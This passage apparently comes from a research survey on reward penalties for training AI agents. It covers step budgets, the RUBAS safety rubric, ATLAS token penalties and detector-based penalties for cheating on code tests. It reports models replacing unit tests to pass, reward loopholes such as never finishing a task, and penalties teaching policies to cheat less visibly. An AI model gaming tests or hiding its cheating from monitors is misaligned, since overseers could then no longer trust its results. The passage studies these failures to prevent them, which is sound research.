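| Linear penalty above the limit (Linear-Mag) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 14.01 |

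The fixed penalty of −1, which the developers of the Kimi K3 model also used, generally made agents keep to their budgets most reliably, but they solved fewer tasks within budget than agents that got zero for overspending. This may be because the penalty makes stopping the better choice when success is unlikely. Suppose an agent near its limit can either stop and earn 0, or continue and either solve the task in time, with probability p, or overspend. If overspending earns 0, continuing is worth p, so it is never worse than stopping. If overspending earns −1, continuing is worth p − (1 − p), so stopping is better whenever p is below 50%. Lamb and colleagues likewise suggest that the heavier penalty may make agents hesitate near the limit.

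A penalty can also be too weak. Under the linear penalty in the last row, a solved task never earns less than 0.5, however far the agent exceeds its budget, so the agent has little incentive to stay within it. Adding a learned fixed penalty reduced the gap from 14.01 points to 2.92. This fixed penalty rises when the agent exceeds a particular budget too often and falls when it rarely does. The fixed penalty alone left a gap of 7.46 points, perhaps because it cancels out in a group where every rollout exceeds the budget. In such a group, the linear penalty still distinguishes a small excess from a large one.

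Two of the rules penalise spending from the start, like the step cost above, so a quick failure gets a higher reward than a slow one. These rules did slightly worse on average than giving zero reward for overspending, and cutting agents off at the limit did worse still. Lamb and colleagues point out that an agent allowed to continue past the limit also learns from its actions there, because those actions get a negative advantage if another rollout in the group succeeded within budget.

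Agents rewarded only for task success often exceeded their budgets, and they solved fewer tasks within budget than agents trained with the better rules. Some of the improvement came from doing more in each step, as the prompt had recommended. With a budget of ten steps, the larger model made about 1.9 app calls per step after training with three of the better rules, compared with about one after training on success alone. This is what the designer wanted if the budget was meant to limit steps, but if it was meant to limit calls, the agent has avoided the penalty without reducing the number of calls.

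Most of these comparisons use one training run per setting and one family of models, so they do not establish a ranking of the leading rules. Dual had the smallest average gap, but Sigmoid-Gate had the best result at 20.1% of individual budgets, more than any other rule. No rule made agents keep to every budget, so enforcing a strict limit still requires a cutoff when the agent is in use.

### Penalties for unsafe agents

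An agent can avoid every unsafe action by refusing every request, so a reward for safety must also reward useful work. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a four-part rubric: whether the agent chooses its tools safely, gives them safe inputs, writes a safe final response, and helps the user. Programs check every criterion except refusal, which a language model judges. Each part gets a score from −1 to 1, and the rubric score is the weighted average of these four scores.

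The weights depend on the request. For harmful requests, the choice of tools and the final response carry 92% of the weight, and helpfulness carries none. For harmless ones, helpfulness carries two thirds. Harmful requests make up 2,000 of the 2,353 training tasks, so most of the training gives no credit for helpfulness.

Two fixed penalties address ways the policy could get around the rubric. A run that reaches the token limit before finishing gets −0.5 instead of a rubric score. A finished run loses 0.6 if the reasoning before its final response is empty, because the policy might otherwise drop its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria.

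Scoring these rules by hand shows that a policy that does badly on a task could raise its reward by never finishing. If all the criteria have equal weight, a finished run that meets a share p of them gets 2p − 1, which is less than the −0.5 for not finishing when p is below 25%. If the finished run's reasoning is also empty, that threshold rises to 55%. A penalty for not finishing below −1.6, the lowest possible score for a finished run, would remove this incentive. The penalty for empty reasoning is also easy to avoid, since any text is enough.

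Loye and colleagues compared RUBAS with a simpler reward that checks only whether the agent refused and which tools it used. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They used the RUBAS reward to choose the pairs. Risk is the average over four safety tests, and lower is better. Tool accuracy is the score on a test of correct function calls, and the last column measures resistance to made-up claims about tools.

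| Model | Training | Risk | Tool accuracy | Resistance to made-up claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 52.7 | 83.7 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Simple rules | 24.2 | 80.8 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 37.6 | 60.7 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 54.8 | 85.3 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Simple rules | 26.4 | 81.2 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | DPO | 11.8 | 0.2 | 24.3 |
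| Qwen3-14B | RUBAS | 24.8 | 82.5 | 58.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | None | 37.1 | 68.4 | 8.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Simple rules | 24.6 | 0.0 | 9.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | DPO | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | RUBAS | 28.2 | 71.0 | 18.5 |

The two policies with the lowest risk scores had stopped working. They repeated text or made no tool calls, so they could do little harm. Loye and colleagues exclude such runs from their ranking, but ranking by safety scores alone would have put these two first.

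Among the working policies in the table, RUBAS had the lowest risk for each model. The two Qwen models lost 4.2 and 2.8 points of tool accuracy, while GLM-4.7-Flash gained 2.6. Widespread refusal would have lowered tool accuracy much more, but the test does not show whether the agents became more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Attacks that place malicious instructions in the prompt also still succeeded 78.0% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, which the average obscures.

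Removing one part of the rubric at a time had mixed effects on the smallest model. Without the criteria for the final response, its safety score fell by 12.0 points. Without the helpfulness part, tool accuracy fell by 2.1 points and safety rose slightly, as one would expect if that part discourages refusal. Without the criteria for tool inputs, safety rose by 6.2 points and tool accuracy fell by 3.8. None of these runs removed the −0.6 or −0.5 penalty, so it is unclear whether either helped.

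### A penalty that removed its fault

In *ATLAS*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed individual penalties, and accuracy fell. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images. Its vocabulary includes five special tokens for visual operations, such as drawing a line or marking a region. The reward gives points for a correct answer and the right format, plus a bonus for using special tokens when the answer is correct. It subtracts points for exceeding a length limit and for using too many special tokens.

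| Reward | Accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual reasoning |
|---|---|
| Complete | 51.3% |
| Without the format reward | 50.0% |
| Without the length penalty | 49.2% |
| Without the penalty for too many special tokens | 47.0% |

Without the penalty for overuse, the model produced up to 18.7 special tokens per answer, compared with a reported average of 4.8 for an ATLAS response. Without the length penalty, answers became less accurate and 43.8% longer.

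Guo and colleagues explain the overuse of special tokens as an attempt to collect more of the bonus. That explanation is incomplete because the bonus, as they describe it, requires only one special token and a correct answer, so repeating the tokens should not increase it. Their training method also gives special tokens extra weight in each update, which could have encouraged repetition whenever an answer scored well.

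Whatever the cause, it is hard for the model to avoid this penalty in an unwanted way. A program counts the tokens, so no judge can miss them, and the easiest way to escape the penalty is to use fewer, which is what the designer wants. If the model stops using them altogether, it loses the bonus. The penalty starts only above a threshold, so normal use is not penalised. The experiment shows that a penalty can help when another part of the reward, or of the training method, encourages excess, but not that it would work for faults that are harder to detect.

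### Penalising flagged cheating or discarding it

Cheating is harder to detect than repeated tokens. An open-source benchmark tests ways to use an imperfect detector, using programming problems and Qwen3-4B. The model earns 3 points if its program passes the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting, but a loophole lets the program replace the tests. The model tried this in 0.09% of its answers before training and cheated in 79% after 200 steps of ordinary GRPO.

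The benchmark compares two ways to handle an answer that a detector flags. One subtracts 3 points, which cancels the reward for passing the tests. The other drops the answer from the update, so the policy learns nothing from it.

With a perfect detector, cheating was close to 0% when flagged programs were penalised and 0.9% when they were dropped, and both policies solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Less accurate detectors reduced coding performance with either method because they also flagged honest programs. Penalising an honest program makes everything in it less likely, while dropping it only removes it from training. At equal detector accuracy, coding scores were about 2.3 points higher with dropping than with the penalty.

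The penalty prevented cheating better than dropping flagged answers did. Across all the detectors, cheating rose above 20% in one run with the penalty and in four with dropping. When a detector flags most of the answers, dropping them leaves few for the update, and any cheating the detector missed makes up a large share of those. A language-model judge flagged most of the cheating but also many honest programs. Two of the three runs that dropped the answers it flagged ended in cheating, and coding performance fell with both the penalty and dropping.

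The size of the penalty also matters. In one run, a detector with 90% accuracy did not prevent cheating, because cheating still earned more on average than failing honestly. A flagged cheat earned the 0.5 for formatting and a missed one earned 3.5, so cheating earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. An honest program that failed the tests earned only 0.5. Any penalty above about 3.33 would reverse this order. With a penalty of 4, for example, cheating would earn −0.1 on average, but a correct program flagged by mistake would earn −0.5.

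Other experiments also favour larger penalties. In *hacktrace* (2026), the reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a multiple of the detector's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. With a multiple below 1, even a cheat that the detector flags with full confidence gets a higher reward than an honest failure. After 120 steps with a multiple of 1, between 30% and 39% of attempts were cheating, depending on the detector. With a multiple of 10 and the better detector, the rate was 1.5%. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that larger penalties suppressed cheating more and preserved performance on the real task, though its penalties relied on knowing which answers were cheating.

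The benchmark used only three training runs per setting. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a follow-up with ten runs per setting, found that simple penalties based on realistic detectors mostly failed. It also found that penalising detected cheating can teach a policy to cheat less visibly.
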